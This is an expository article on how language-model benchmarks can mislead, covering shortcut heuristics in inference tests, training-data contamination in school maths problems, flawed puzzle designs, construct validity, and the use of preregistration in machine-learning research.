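A language model may answer a test question correctly because it has the ability being tested, or because an easier method gives the same answer. An ordinary test set cannot separate the two, since both give the right answer to most of its questions. Researchers therefore write questions on which the ability and the easier method lead to different answers.

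### Three shortcuts in sentence inference

In natural language inference, a program reads a premise and a second sentence and decides whether the premise makes the second sentence true (entailment), makes it false, or does neither. In 2019 the main benchmark for this was MNLI, which has about 393,000 training pairs. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, got 84% of MNLI's test pairs right.

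McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that such models relied on three shortcuts. With each one, a model judges the second sentence true merely because it resembles part of the premise.

| Shortcut: the second sentence is true if... | A pair where this works | A pair where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| all its words are in the premise | The lawyer was advised by the actor. → The actor advised the lawyer. | The doctor was paid by the actor. → The doctor paid the actor. |
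| it is an unbroken run of words in the premise | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. → Tourists helped the lawyer. | The doctor near the actor danced. → The actor danced. |
| it is a complete clause or phrase of the premise | Before the actor slept, the senator ran. → The actor slept. | If the artist slept, the actor ran. → The artist slept. |

MNLI rewards these shortcuts. In its training data, 2,158 pairs fit the word-overlap shortcut and only 261 contradict it. About half of those 261 have a negation in the premise but not the hypothesis, so a model could handle them with another shortcut based on the word "not".

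To test their suspicion, McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS from 30 sentence templates, with 1,000 pairs for each. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly, so that a model could not succeed by picking the more likely event. The shortcuts give the right answer for half of the templates and the wrong answer for the rest. A model that uses the shortcuts should therefore be nearly perfect on the first half and nearly always wrong on the second, while a model that merely finds the sentences hard should make mistakes on both halves.

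BERT and three older kinds of network, all trained on MNLI, were almost always right where the shortcut worked but mostly scored below 10% where it failed. BERT got 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Averaging the two halves hides this difference. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT scored 52% on the whole of HANS, which is close to chance, but only 9.5%, 1.4% and 5.3% on the pairs where the three shortcuts fail.

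To check whether HANS was simply too difficult, McCoy and colleagues gave part of it to 95 online workers, who got 76% right, and three linguists, who got 97%. Similar online workers got 92% right on MNLI. The workers who took HANS did about equally well whether the second sentence followed from the first (75%) or not (77%), so they were not using the shortcuts.

The networks might also have been unable to learn the difference, so the team retrained them with 30,000 extra pairs from the same templates, about 8% more data. Most then did very well on HANS. BERT's MNLI score barely moved, from 84.1% to 84.4%, so MNLI scores alone would not reveal which BERT failed on HANS and which passed. The retraining was only a partial fix, because when the extra pairs included many with a passive first sentence where the second did not follow, but none where it did, BERT got 0% on the missing kind. It had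 apparently learned a new shortcut about passives.

### Later models on the same task

Models trained on MNLI kept learning the shortcuts for years. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025), fine-tuned baseline models answered "entailment" for 94.7% of HANS pairs, although that answer is correct for only half of them.

Large language models can attempt the task without such training. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested six models from the Llama 3.1 and Mistral families that had not been tuned to follow instructions. The models did poorly on HANS with no solved examples in the prompt. A single example helped a lot, and the gains levelled off at around ten. The team also searched the training data of two models it had trained itself and found almost no HANS sentences, so recall is unlikely to explain those models' results. The solved examples may have helped simply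 by showing the models what kind of trick to expect.

A newer test, from *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026), removes words instead of rearranging them. It deletes the nouns from MNLI sentence pairs and measures how much of a model's lead over random guessing remains. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 81.5% on intact pairs and kept 56% of its lead without nouns, for an accuracy of about 60%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a newer model, kept 49%.

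The DeepSeek figure depends on a correction for the model's general leaning towards one answer. Without nouns, DeepSeek gave its most frequent answer to 65% of pairs, up from 38%. By plain accuracy, it would have kept only 22% of its lead. With the correction, it distinguished the pairs much better than plain accuracy would suggest.

A model that does well without nouns may be using shortcuts or remembering the benchmark, but some pairs also contain enough information to answer without their nouns. With the nouns removed, GPT-4o kept only 26% of its lead on ANLI, a set that people wrote to fool earlier models. That fits the shortcut explanation, because the writers would have discarded pairs that shortcuts solve, but ANLI's sentences may also depend more on their nouns.

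### Did models solve school mathematics or remember it?

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 word problems that need only the four operations of arithmetic. OpenAI published it in 2021, and by June 2024 the best language models scored over 95%. Companies train these models on text from the internet, so the models may have seen the test problems before. If they remembered the problems instead of solving them, their scores should fall on new problems of the same difficulty.

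Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, built GSM1k, a new set of grade school arithmetic problems, much as Recht and colleagues had rebuilt ImageNet. They hired people to write 2,108 problems without help from language models. A second group solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded every problem on which the two answers differed. After a further audit, the team kept 1,205 problems whose answers were about as large as those in GSM8K.

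A replica can be harder than the original by accident, as the ImageNet rebuild was, so the team checked for that:

- People who saw four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing.
- In 15 minutes, people solved 4.07 GSM8K problems on average and 4.36 new ones.
- Two older models whose training data predate GSM8K did about equally well on both sets.

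The recall hypothesis was partly right. Accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems, and nearly all sizes and versions of the Phi and Mistral models did worse on them. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop, and the Claude models did slightly better on the new problems, which may have been a little easier.

Zhang and colleagues then derived another prediction. A model that has seen a text in training should find it more probable, so models with larger drops should also assign higher probabilities to the GSM8K test problems. For each model they computed

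(1 / number of characters) × sum of log p(each token, given the ones before it).

This score had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the size of the drop (p = 0.03). The abstract calls 0.36 an r², but if it is a correlation, as in the analysis, r² is only about 0.13 and most of the variation has other causes. Some models don't fit the pattern. The Llemma models' public training data include a few GSM8K problems, yet these models showed almost no drop. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops, although it assigned the test problems fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that some models overfit to GSM8K indirectly, for example through training on very similar problems or choosing the final version of a model by its GSM8K score.

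The results do not support the stronger claim that models only remember answers. Phi-2 scored 6% lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have removed the original problems from the training data of its largest model alone. A sufficiently capable model can apparently solve the problems whether or not it has seen them.

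### New names, new numbers and five small kiwis

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K test problems into templates with slots for names and numbers, then generated 50 versions of each to make 50 test sets of 100 questions. They tested 25 models on these sets, reasoning that a model that works through the logic should do equally well on every version because the steps stay the same.

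Changing only the names left accuracy close to its original level, while changing the numbers lowered it more. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was on the high side of the scores on the new sets. Gemma2-9B's scores on its best and worst sets differed by more than 12 points. The researchers also made problems harder by adding clauses. One problem asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call at a rate that falls after ten minutes, and its harder versions add another price cut and then a discount. Accuracy fell and varied more with each added clause.

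The most widely cited change that Mirzadeh and colleagues made to their test questions was to add a clause that doesn't affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Accuracy fell for all 25 models, by more than 65% for Phi-3-mini. In most cases it didn't recover even when the prompt included eight solved versions of the same question without the added clause. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models do not reason formally and instead imitate steps from their training data.

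Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) re-examined these numbers in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* and found the variation between sets unsurprising. Under the standard-error formula used for the rebuilt ImageNet, a model with 80% accuracy has a standard error of 4 points on a set of 100 questions, so the best and worst of 50 independent sets would typically be about 18 points apart. The greater variation on harder questions is also expected, because the standard error rises from 2.2 points at 95% accuracy to 5 points at 50%.

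They then compared each model's score on the original 100 questions with its average on the new ones. Three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new questions, one did significantly better, and the other 21 showed no significant difference. The 21 nonsignificant results are weak evidence that nothing changed, since a score from only 100 questions is uncertain by about 8 points either way. When they tested seven models together, one from each family, the decline was barely significant for the largest models (p = 0.047) and not quite significant for the smallest (p = 0.078).

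Some of the decline may also come from harder arithmetic. In Mirzadeh and colleagues' example template, the original problem has 62 toys, but the total in the new versions ranges from 100 to 500. Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two models get sums of various sizes right. They estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would do all the arithmetic in this problem correctly 82.1% of the time with the larger numbers and 86.6% with numbers near the original. That 4.5-point gap is close to the model's full 5.9-point decline on the benchmark. For Llama3-8B the gap was only 0.8 points, and both estimates come from one template out of 100. Mirzadeh and colleagues maintain that their numbers stay within a range that the models handle well.

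All the models did significantly worse when the irrelevant clause was added, and arithmetic slips cannot explain an answer of 185. The cause is still unclear, because people who write school problems seldom mention small kiwis for no reason, and a model may have assumed that the clause mattered. Ivanova and colleagues suggest warning in the prompt that some information may be irrelevant. If accuracy then recovered, the errors would be due to the model's assumption about the question rather than its logic.

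These results describe the models of 2024. Models have since performed at gold-medal level in the ICPC World Finals, a university programming contest, as *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions as background. The paper tested 18 recent models on elementary questions, and they averaged 98% on the original arithmetic and rule-following questions.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

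*The Illusion of Thinking*, a June 2025 Apple paper that shares several authors with GSM-Symbolic, replaced word problems with puzzles of adjustable size. It tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves. The researchers expected models without a general method to fail beyond a certain size. Accuracy did collapse to zero as the puzzles grew, which they took as evidence of a limit on the models' reasoning.

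But a model had to print every move, and its output length was limited. The table shows the effect, assuming each move takes about ten tokens and the model gets each move right 99.9% of the time.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the answer | Chance that every move is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically zero |

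*Calculated for a model whose ability never changes.*

With a limit of 64,000 tokens, no model can print the answer for 13 disks, however well it understands the puzzle. Alex Lawsen raised this objection in a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, and reported that models could write a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. The last column shows another confound. A model with a constant error rate of one move in a thousand also appears to collapse as disks are added.

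A second puzzle had a worse flaw. Pairs of people must cross a river under a rule about who may be left with whom. With a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for more than five pairs, yet the test included larger groups, and even a model that correctly recognised these cases as impossible would have scored zero on them.

The objection about impossible puzzles is stronger than the one about output limits. On the Tower of Hanoi, the models already failed at around eight to ten disks, well before the answer alone would have hit the output limit. Another 2025 paper, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles. With only solvable river crossings, the models solved cases with more than 100 pairs, so impossible puzzles had caused the apparent collapse. On the Tower of Hanoi, the models still had trouble at around eight disks even when they could give their moves in stages.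 That is a real weakness, but nobody has shown that it came from a lack of reasoning rather than accumulated mistakes.

The original design could have included all of this. A search program can confirm that every puzzle has a solution, and an experimenter can record whether each failed run ended in a wrong move or reached the output limit.

### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly and colleagues at Google built a benchmark of 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. The team kept an original only if at least three of four people had solved it without tools. It also kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had answered wrong, so the scores do not estimate how often models fail on simple questions in general.

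Each of the 18 models answered every question six times. From these runs the team calculated two main scores: single-try accuracy, and the probability of getting all four questions in a family right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in a row. If a model answers a question correctly c times out of six, the probability that four runs drawn at random are all correct is

(number of ways to choose 4 from c) / (number of ways to choose 4 from 6).

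For c = 5 this is 5/15, or a third. If a model answers three questions in a family correctly on all six tries and misses the fourth once in six tries, it therefore has 96% single-try accuracy and 33% consistent accuracy on that family.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
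| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The five best models got 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 85.8% on the consistent measure. Every model solved almost every family at least once. It is unclear whether this is poor by human standards, because each person answered only the original question in a family, and only once. Individual people got 90.8% of the final original questions right. Someone with that accuracy would get four questions in a row right about 68% of the time if their errors were independent.

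The variants help test why models fail. A model that lacks an ability should fail the whole family, while one that has the ability but slips should fail single questions. Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had just one failed question. Gemini 4 Carbon's consistent score was 80.5%, close to the 77.4% expected if its failures on the four questions were unrelated. But random slips don't explain all the failures, because different models often failed the same question. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant accounted for 78 failed runs, compared with 11 for the other three questions combined.

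Of the 5,823 failed runs, 95% were wrong answers, 3% were refusals and 2% hit the output limit. The limit affected Claude Haiku 5.5 most, cutting off 2% of its runs. Because one cut-off run makes the whole family count as failed, this affected 15% of its families. Counting its cut-offs and other non-answers as correct would raise its consistent score from 41.6% to 45.6%.

The language model Claude Fable 5.2 sorted the wrong answers by cause and attributed 73% to errors of visual perception. The largest groups were misjudged positions, directions or paths (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounted objects (23%). In 8%, the tested model missed a changed detail and solved the familiar version of the puzzle or accepted a false premise. The recall hypothesis predicts these errors, which occurred in less than 1% of all runs, though the rate must be higher on questions that resemble a well-known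 puzzle. The labels are approximate because Claude Fable 5.2 was itself one of the tested models and saw only one failed answer per model and question. A second judge, from Google, assigned the same cause in 84% of cases.

An ablation supports the distinction between seeing and reasoning. When Kelly and colleagues reduced how much Gemini 4 Carbon reasons before answering, its consistent score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision questions.

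### Does the score measure the ability?

Construct validity is the extent to which a score measures the ability that the researcher names. GSM8K certainly measures the share of its problems that a model gets right, but "mathematical reasoning" is a construct, and the score supports a claim about it only with further assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka write this as

measurement and assumptions → conclusion,

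and ask researchers to state the intended conclusion, list the conditions it needs, gather evidence for and against each one, and narrow the conclusion to fit. Their conditions grow more demanding as the conclusion gets broader. The table applies them to a high GSM8K score in 2024.

| Conclusion | What it requires | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model will do as well on new problems of the same kind | Test problems that are independent of the model, a random sample, and numerous | GSM1k: true of the leading models, but not of several other families |
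| It will do well on related tests | Similar results on other problems and scoring rules | GSM-Symbolic: mostly with new names, but not with irrelevant clauses |
| It can reason mathematically | Problems and scoring that capture reasoning | Disputed, since a wrong sum counts against reasoning |
| A school should use it as a tutor | A score that reflects usefulness, and no unfair or harmful effects | None from these tests |

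Freiesleben and Zezulka add separate conditions for concluding that something cannot be done. In a 2017 contest to predict how teenagers' lives would turn out, all 160 models did badly, and the best result for any outcome was 0.23 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This would show that lives are unpredictable only if the models were varied enough, there was enough data, and the data included the important facts about each family. *The Illusion of Thinking* drew a similar conclusion from models' failures, and first needed to rule out impossible puzzles and output limits as causes.

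*Measuring what matters* (Bean, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading AI conferences. Only 16% used statistical tests in their comparisons. About half targeted something abstract, such as "reasoning" or "harmlessness", without a clear and agreed definition, and only half justified the claim that they measured what they were meant to. And 38% reused existing benchmarks or exams, which raises the risk that models have already seen the questions.

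A benchmark's labels can also make its scores misleading. Madaan and colleagues examined 40 MNLI pairs that the largest Llama model got "wrong" and found that every one was open to interpretation. In one pair, the premise is that you could annex Cuba "but they wouldn't like that a bit", and the second sentence is that annexing Cuba is a great idea. MNLI labels this a contradiction. Of 100 people who judged the pair, 69 agreed with the label and 31 chose the model's answer, that the premise leaves the question open. For a model at this level, a higher MNLI score may mostly reflect closer agreement with the majority of human judges.

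A program can also match human averages on tests borrowed from psychology without responding to the content of the questions. *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* illustrates this with personality questionnaires, in which people rate statements from 1 to 5 and some statements are scored in reverse. A program that always answers 4 gets 4 on the ordinary items and 2 on the reversed ones. If there are equally many of each, it averages 3, which is within the range of human averages (2.89 to 3.66 in one sample). A researcher who compared only averages would conclude that the program has a human-like personality. HANS is a much riskier test of the claim it examines, because a model that relies on word overlap is certain to fail half of it.

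The paper calls for evidence of measurement invariance, which means that a person and a model with the same level of a trait should have the same chances of giving each answer. Results from Kelly and colleagues suggest that human and model scores lack this property. Across 19 kinds of question, those that were easier for people tended to be harder for models, with a rank correlation of −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and easily counted objects in pictures, which was among the models' weakest skills. A model's failure to count objects in a photograph is therefore poor evidence about its logic, even if the same failure might reasonably raise doubts about a person's.

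## Preregistration: stating the hypothesis before the experiment

McCoy and colleagues predicted where models would fail on HANS before they ran the test. Suppose instead that a researcher has no hypothesis, runs a model on 30 kinds of sentence, and looks for a kind on which it does badly. If the model has no particular weakness, and each kind has a 5% chance of looking weak by luck, the chance that at least one looks weak is

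1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79.

A researcher who tests a model on many kinds of sentence and finds a significant result for passives can write "we hypothesised that the model cannot handle passives" and report the p-value for passives. Readers will think the result had a one in twenty chance of arising by luck, but the chance of getting such a result for at least one kind of sentence was about four in five. A new batch of passive sentences would be a real test, because the same result would be unlikely to occur by luck again.

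In 1998 the psychologist Norbert Kerr coined the term HARKing for "hypothesizing after the results are known". Lange and colleagues point out that people also do it without meaning to, because hindsight makes a result look like what they expected. In machine learning, according to *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (2019), researchers often start from an existing solution, change it slightly, and supply the hypothesis afterwards. Tuning makes this easier. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) warns that a search over enough settings is almost certain to turn up false positives.

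### A dated public plan

*Preregistering NLP Research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) describes preregistration as specifying what you are going to do, and what you expect to find, before carrying out the study. Researchers put the plan on a public registry such as the Open Science Framework, which records the date. They can still depart from the plan or explore the data, but they have to say so, and anyone can compare the paper with the plan.

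Preregistering a plan doesn't by itself stop a researcher from leaving an unwelcome result unpublished. Registered reports address this problem. Reviewers judge the question and the design before any results exist, and the journal commits to publishing the study whatever the results are. Forde and Paganini cite a study of 127 registered reports in biomedicine and psychology, 61% of which had negative results.

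Research on prediction needs its own form of preregistration. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) offers a short template in which researchers fix the question, data, metrics and baselines before they use the test set. Nobody can list every setting of a neural network in advance, so *Perspectives on Machine Learning* suggests registering the range of settings to search, or the tuning procedure itself.

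Several papers from 2026 show how researchers preregister experiments. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), which studies a way of steering language models by altering their internal signals, the researchers wrote down before every paid experiment what they would conclude from each possible outcome, including the bad ones. Two of the bad outcomes occurred. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) provides weaker evidence of preregistration. The researchers froze the plan for one study on 26 October 2026 and published its hash, a fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file. But the date is recorded only in their private repository, so readers can check that a copy is genuine but not when it was written. The researchers acknowledge this, and also that they wrote the plan after two earlier studies had shown the direction of the pattern. In *Pre-registered tests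 of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026), which reports a negative result, the researchers disclose that they wrote software to enforce their plan but never connected it, and found no evidence that it ever ran.

### Exploration presented as confirmation

Exploratory research looks for patterns and produces hypotheses, while confirmatory research tests hypotheses fixed in advance, on data that wasn't used to form them. Herrmann and colleagues argue that most empirical machine learning research is exploratory but is presented as confirmatory.

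Herrmann and colleagues start from the typical paper, which introduces a method and shows that it beats older ones. The method's designers know it better than its rivals, may have picked datasets that suit it, and are more likely to be published if it wins. A win under these conditions is a reason to investigate the method further, but readers often take the method's superiority as established. Herrmann and colleagues list cases where it wasn't. A 2018 study of language modelling found that a standard older network, properly tuned, outperformed more recent ones. A 2019 review of clinical prediction found no benefit from machine learning over logistic regression, a simple statistical method.

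They don't consider exploration inferior, and want more exploration that aims at understanding and doesn't end in a new method. For confirmation they recommend replications and neutral comparisons, in which people about equally familiar with several existing methods compare them under a design fixed beforehand. Even these can't be confirmatory in the strictest sense, because nobody can say what population of datasets a benchmark represents, so it is unclear which other datasets a result should apply to.

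Lange and colleagues explain why a paper that introduces a method can seldom also confirm that it works. There is no earlier evidence from which to plan a proper test, and the designers are not neutral. They have also often used the test datasets, or at least known published results on them, while developing the method, so it is evaluated on data that influenced its design.

Their example of strict confirmation is a test of a physical theory which implied that a fair coin tends to land on the side it started on. A team registered nearly every detail of the test before flipping coins 350,757 times, and the results supported the theory. Most work on methods falls between strict confirmation and free exploration. Some of the group that uses the coin example had run the comparison of survival predictions whose ranking turned out to depend on the analysts' choices. They had fixed much of its design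 beforehand but still had to improvise parts of it.

To see what researchers report, Lange and colleagues read 122 research articles from 2023 issues of two biostatistics journals. Of these, 115 studied how methods behave on simulated or real data.

| What the survey counted | Articles out of 115 |
|---|---|
| Called any of its research "exploratory" or "confirmatory" | 0 |
| Stated hypotheses explicitly | 1 |
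| Evaluated a method proposed in the same article | 106 |
| Evaluated only existing methods | 9 |

Even the article with hypotheses didn't count as confirmatory, because its authors had proposed some of the methods themselves, used simplified simulations without justifying them, and never said where the hypotheses came from. Other articles often described their results as "as expected", which suggests that many researchers have predictions but don't write them down. Lange and colleagues call exploratory findings presented as tests "pseudo-confirmatory" and suspect they are common.

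The survey can't show how common they are in machine learning. It covers biostatistics, and both journals ask for new methodology, so the 106 partly reflects where the team looked. Machine learning has an added difficulty because its papers keep reusing a few popular datasets. A separate survey that Lange and colleagues cite found that more than 65% of 103 papers from major machine learning conferences used three datasets or fewer. A researcher who registers a prediction about a popular dataset has usually already seen other people's results on it.

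### A hypothesis checked by lookup

Language models can now propose hypotheses by the hundred, but testing which ones are true is slow. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, avoided the wait by using NAS-Bench-201, a benchmark in which the experiments had already been done. Its image-recognition networks are built from copies of a small block with six connections, and each connection carries one of five operations, such as a 3×3 convolution, a plain copy, or nothing. The benchmark lists the accuracy of all 5⁶ = 15,625 networks on three image datasets.

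The hypotheses concern changes whose effect depends on another part of the block. One example is that putting a 3×3 convolution on connection 2 helps less when connection 0 is missing. This is plausible, because connection 2 begins where connection 0 ends and would have nothing to work on. To check it, a program takes the 12,500 networks that don't yet have that convolution, looks up each one's accuracy before and after the change, and computes

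average change where connection 0 is missing − average change where it is present.

The result is −1.93, −2.73 and −2.57 percentage points on the three datasets. Yang and Shi had decided beforehand that a difference must be at least 2 points in the stated direction on all three, so this hypothesis counts as false because the first dataset falls 0.07 points short. It would have been true with a threshold of 1.5, so a researcher who picked the threshold afterwards could have changed the verdict. Under the 2-point rule, 198 of the 1,740 possible hypotheses (11%) are true. A second table, HPOBench, holds 30,000 combinations of settings for a small network and yields 296 hypotheses, 41 of them true.

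Because a model could get a high share right by proposing only obvious things, Yang and Shi also scored surprise. A panel of other language models estimated how likely each possible hypothesis was, and the researchers adjusted these estimates to match how often such hypotheses turned out true. A set of proposals then scores

sum of (1 if true, 0 if false) − (the panel's estimated probability).

A true hypothesis that the panel put at 0.3 earns 0.7. The convolution example costs 0.97, because the panel was almost sure of it.

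### Seventeen registered stages

The study ran from 21 to 24 October 2026 in 17 stages, each with written criteria for success. According to the team's session logs, the first question about either benchmark came nine minutes after the first plan. In the key comparisons, each procedure had 24 fresh runs, and each run produced ten hypotheses.

The baseline was to ask a model for ten hypotheses. On NAS-Bench-201, 79% of Claude Sonnet 5.5's hypotheses were correct, compared with 11% for random guessing. The team then tried procedures that might do better. One used instructions that an automated search had tuned to please an AI judge, which rated hypotheses for novelty and quality. Another let the model design 100 small experiments and read their results first. A third had the model draft 30 hypotheses and keep the ten that it believed but expected other models to doubt. The table gives some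 of the registered predictions.

| Prediction | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Tuning for the judge raises its ratings but cuts the share of true hypotheses by at least 20 points | Supported; for Opus 5.5 on NAS-Bench-201 the share fell from 87% to 28% |
| Reading 100 experiments first yields more surprising truths on NAS-Bench-201 | Supported for Opus, refuted for Sonnet, later overturned |
| Drafting 30 and keeping ten raises Sonnet's score for surprise | Supported: 1.77 higher per run, with 83% true |
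| That gain comes from the rule for choosing the ten | Supported: keeping the likeliest ten instead scored 1.96 lower |
| GPT-6 Astra scores higher by reading experiments than by proposing 40 hypotheses at once | Supported on NAS-Bench-201, refuted on HPOBench |
| Removing a note that each experiment was a single run cuts Sonnet's share of true hypotheses on HPOBench by at least 10 points | Inconclusive: it fell by 6 points |

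The last row shows why registering a threshold is useful. The 6-point drop had a p-value of 0.007 even after correcting for multiple tests, and a paper without a registered threshold could have presented it as a confirmed prediction.

Yang and Shi tested the drafting procedure in the order that Lange and colleagues recommend, with exploration before confirmation. An automated search had written the procedure's selection rule, and they chose the procedure only after seeing the results of 19 evaluations of different procedures. A procedure chosen this way has probably benefited from luck, so they fixed a criterion and ran the procedure again. The gain shrank only from 1.98 to 1.77.

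It is less clear how far the gain generalizes. The models often repeated themselves, and only 93 of the 240 hypotheses from the drafting procedure were distinct. The convolution example, which the baseline proposed often and the drafting procedure avoided, contributed most to the gain. When the researchers removed the ten most influential hypotheses from both sides, the gain over the baseline fell to 0.07. A 90% interval for the gain is 1.30 to 2.25 if it allows only for variation between runs, but 0.38 to 3.30 if it also allows for which hypotheses happened to come up. However, the gain held at every threshold from 1 to 3 points, so it doesn't depend on that one near miss. Yang and Shi tested the full procedure with only one model on one table, and both tables are public, so the models may have seen them in training.

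### A flawed measure that passed three tests

The overturned result in the table is the most instructive. Yang and Shi's first measure of surprise counted a hypothesis as surprising if it was true and the panel had thought it less than 50% likely. They asked the panel only for the probability that an effect would be higher under the stated condition, and subtracted that figure from 100 to get the probability that it would be lower.

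The measure overlooked the third possibility, that the condition makes no real difference. Suppose a panel gives "higher" a 20% chance, "lower" 10% and "no difference" 70%. The measure would assign "lower" everything not given to "higher", or 80%, so a true "lower" hypothesis would look obvious when it was very surprising. More than half of the true hypotheses were "lower" hypotheses, and none of these could count as surprising for the Claude models.

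Reading experiments first happened to make Opus propose more "higher" hypotheses on NAS-Bench-201, up from 27% to 53% of its proposals. This shift explained 1.02 of the 1.04 extra surprising truths per run that the team had measured. Three registered stages confirmed the gain before an outside audit pointed to the question. When Yang and Shi asked the panel about all three possibilities, the benefit was refuted in three of the four combinations of Claude model and table, and inconclusive in the fourth. (Opus did gain on NAS-Bench-201 once GPT-6 Astra joined the panel, so the answer also depends on whom a hypothesis is supposed to surprise.)

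Preregistration kept the team from adjusting its analysis after seeing the results, and Yang and Shi say it made the reversal as easy to report as the success. But they had committed to a bad measure before collecting any data, which is again a problem of construct validity, and repeating the test repeated the error. Their remedy is to register a check of the measure as well, here a count of how many true hypotheses of each kind could earn credit. That check would have required only the panel's answers.

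### Twenty-three papers, then three

Machine learning conferences have tried registered reports. After a small trial in computer vision, NeurIPS hosted a pilot workshop in 2020 and another in 2021. In *The pre-registration workshop*, the proposal for the 2021 event, Albanie, Henriques and colleagues accept that benchmarks have been very useful, but object to an incentive to "beat the state of the art" that leads researchers to leave out negative results, so that other groups waste time rediscovering them.

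Authors submitted a plan of up to five pages with no experimental results. If reviewers accepted it, the authors presented it at the workshop, ran the experiments, and could then submit the full paper to a published volume. According to *Pre-registration in a nutshell*, the organisers' guide, the second review only had to establish that the authors had made a good-faith attempt at the planned experiments.

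PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* contains 23 completed papers. For 2021 the organisers accepted ten proposals, but the volume listed in dblp's *2nd Pre-Registration Workshop @ NeurIPS 2021* (2021) contains three papers. The other seven teams may have published elsewhere, or given up when the results disappointed them, which the format was meant to prevent. One likely reason for the low numbers is the delay between proposals, due in September 2021, and results, due in May 2022. A team that skipped the proposal could have sent a finished paper to a larger conference in that time.

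An undated column in the online magazine of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) counted more than 250 journals that accepted registered reports, but only a handful focused on computer science and none was dedicated to AI.

### "Let people do research however they want"

Jan van Gemert, a computer vision researcher at Delft University of Technology, has reservations about prescribing these practices. In his keynote on 25 October 2025, *AI benchmarking for hypothesis-driven science in machine and deep learning?* (van Gemert, 2025), he cited the philosopher Paul Feyerabend's *Against Method* and argued that there is no single way to do science. Some researchers want to build systems and others want to understand them, and he saw no reason to tell the builders to stop. He also thought the field's bad habits, such as tuning on the test set, were less serious than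 the fabrication found in some other sciences, and he trusted the scientific method to correct the errors eventually.

He supports controlled experiments and promotes them through a website, research guidelines and a master's course. His list of the field's troubles includes researchers who confuse speculation with explanation or don't identify the reasons for a gain. He thinks people who want this kind of research should do it and help others who ask.

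Preregistration is compatible with most of this because it limits only what a researcher may call a prediction. Herrmann, Lange and their colleagues value exploration as highly as van Gemert does, and they list the rebuilt ImageNet among influential exploratory studies. Recht and colleagues started that study from a hypothesis, but their most useful result was the linear relationship between old and new scores, which did not follow from the hypothesis.

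The objection is stronger against registration as a general requirement. A plan for an untried method would be mostly guesswork, and *Perspectives on Machine Learning* notes that even psychologists dispute whether the practice suits the development of methods. The time and computing resources required also vary greatly. Yang and Shi could explore, register and retest within four days because checking a hypothesis took only a lookup. A team whose runs each take weeks on expensive hardware would need far more of both for a second round.

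Van Gemert may be too optimistic, though, in expecting science to correct its errors eventually.

### Reviewers and the highest score

Reviewers don't reward corrective work much. Van Gemert complains of their "bold-nr fetish", their attachment to the best score in a table, which papers print in bold. Herrmann and colleagues quote a 2022 paper by Nakkiran and Belkin, who observed that reviewers of purely experimental work often ask for improvements in an application or for a theoretical justification. A study that explains why a method fails may offer neither. Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning*, argue that rating papers mainly by predictive performance makes the field less efficient, and call for the publication of negative results.

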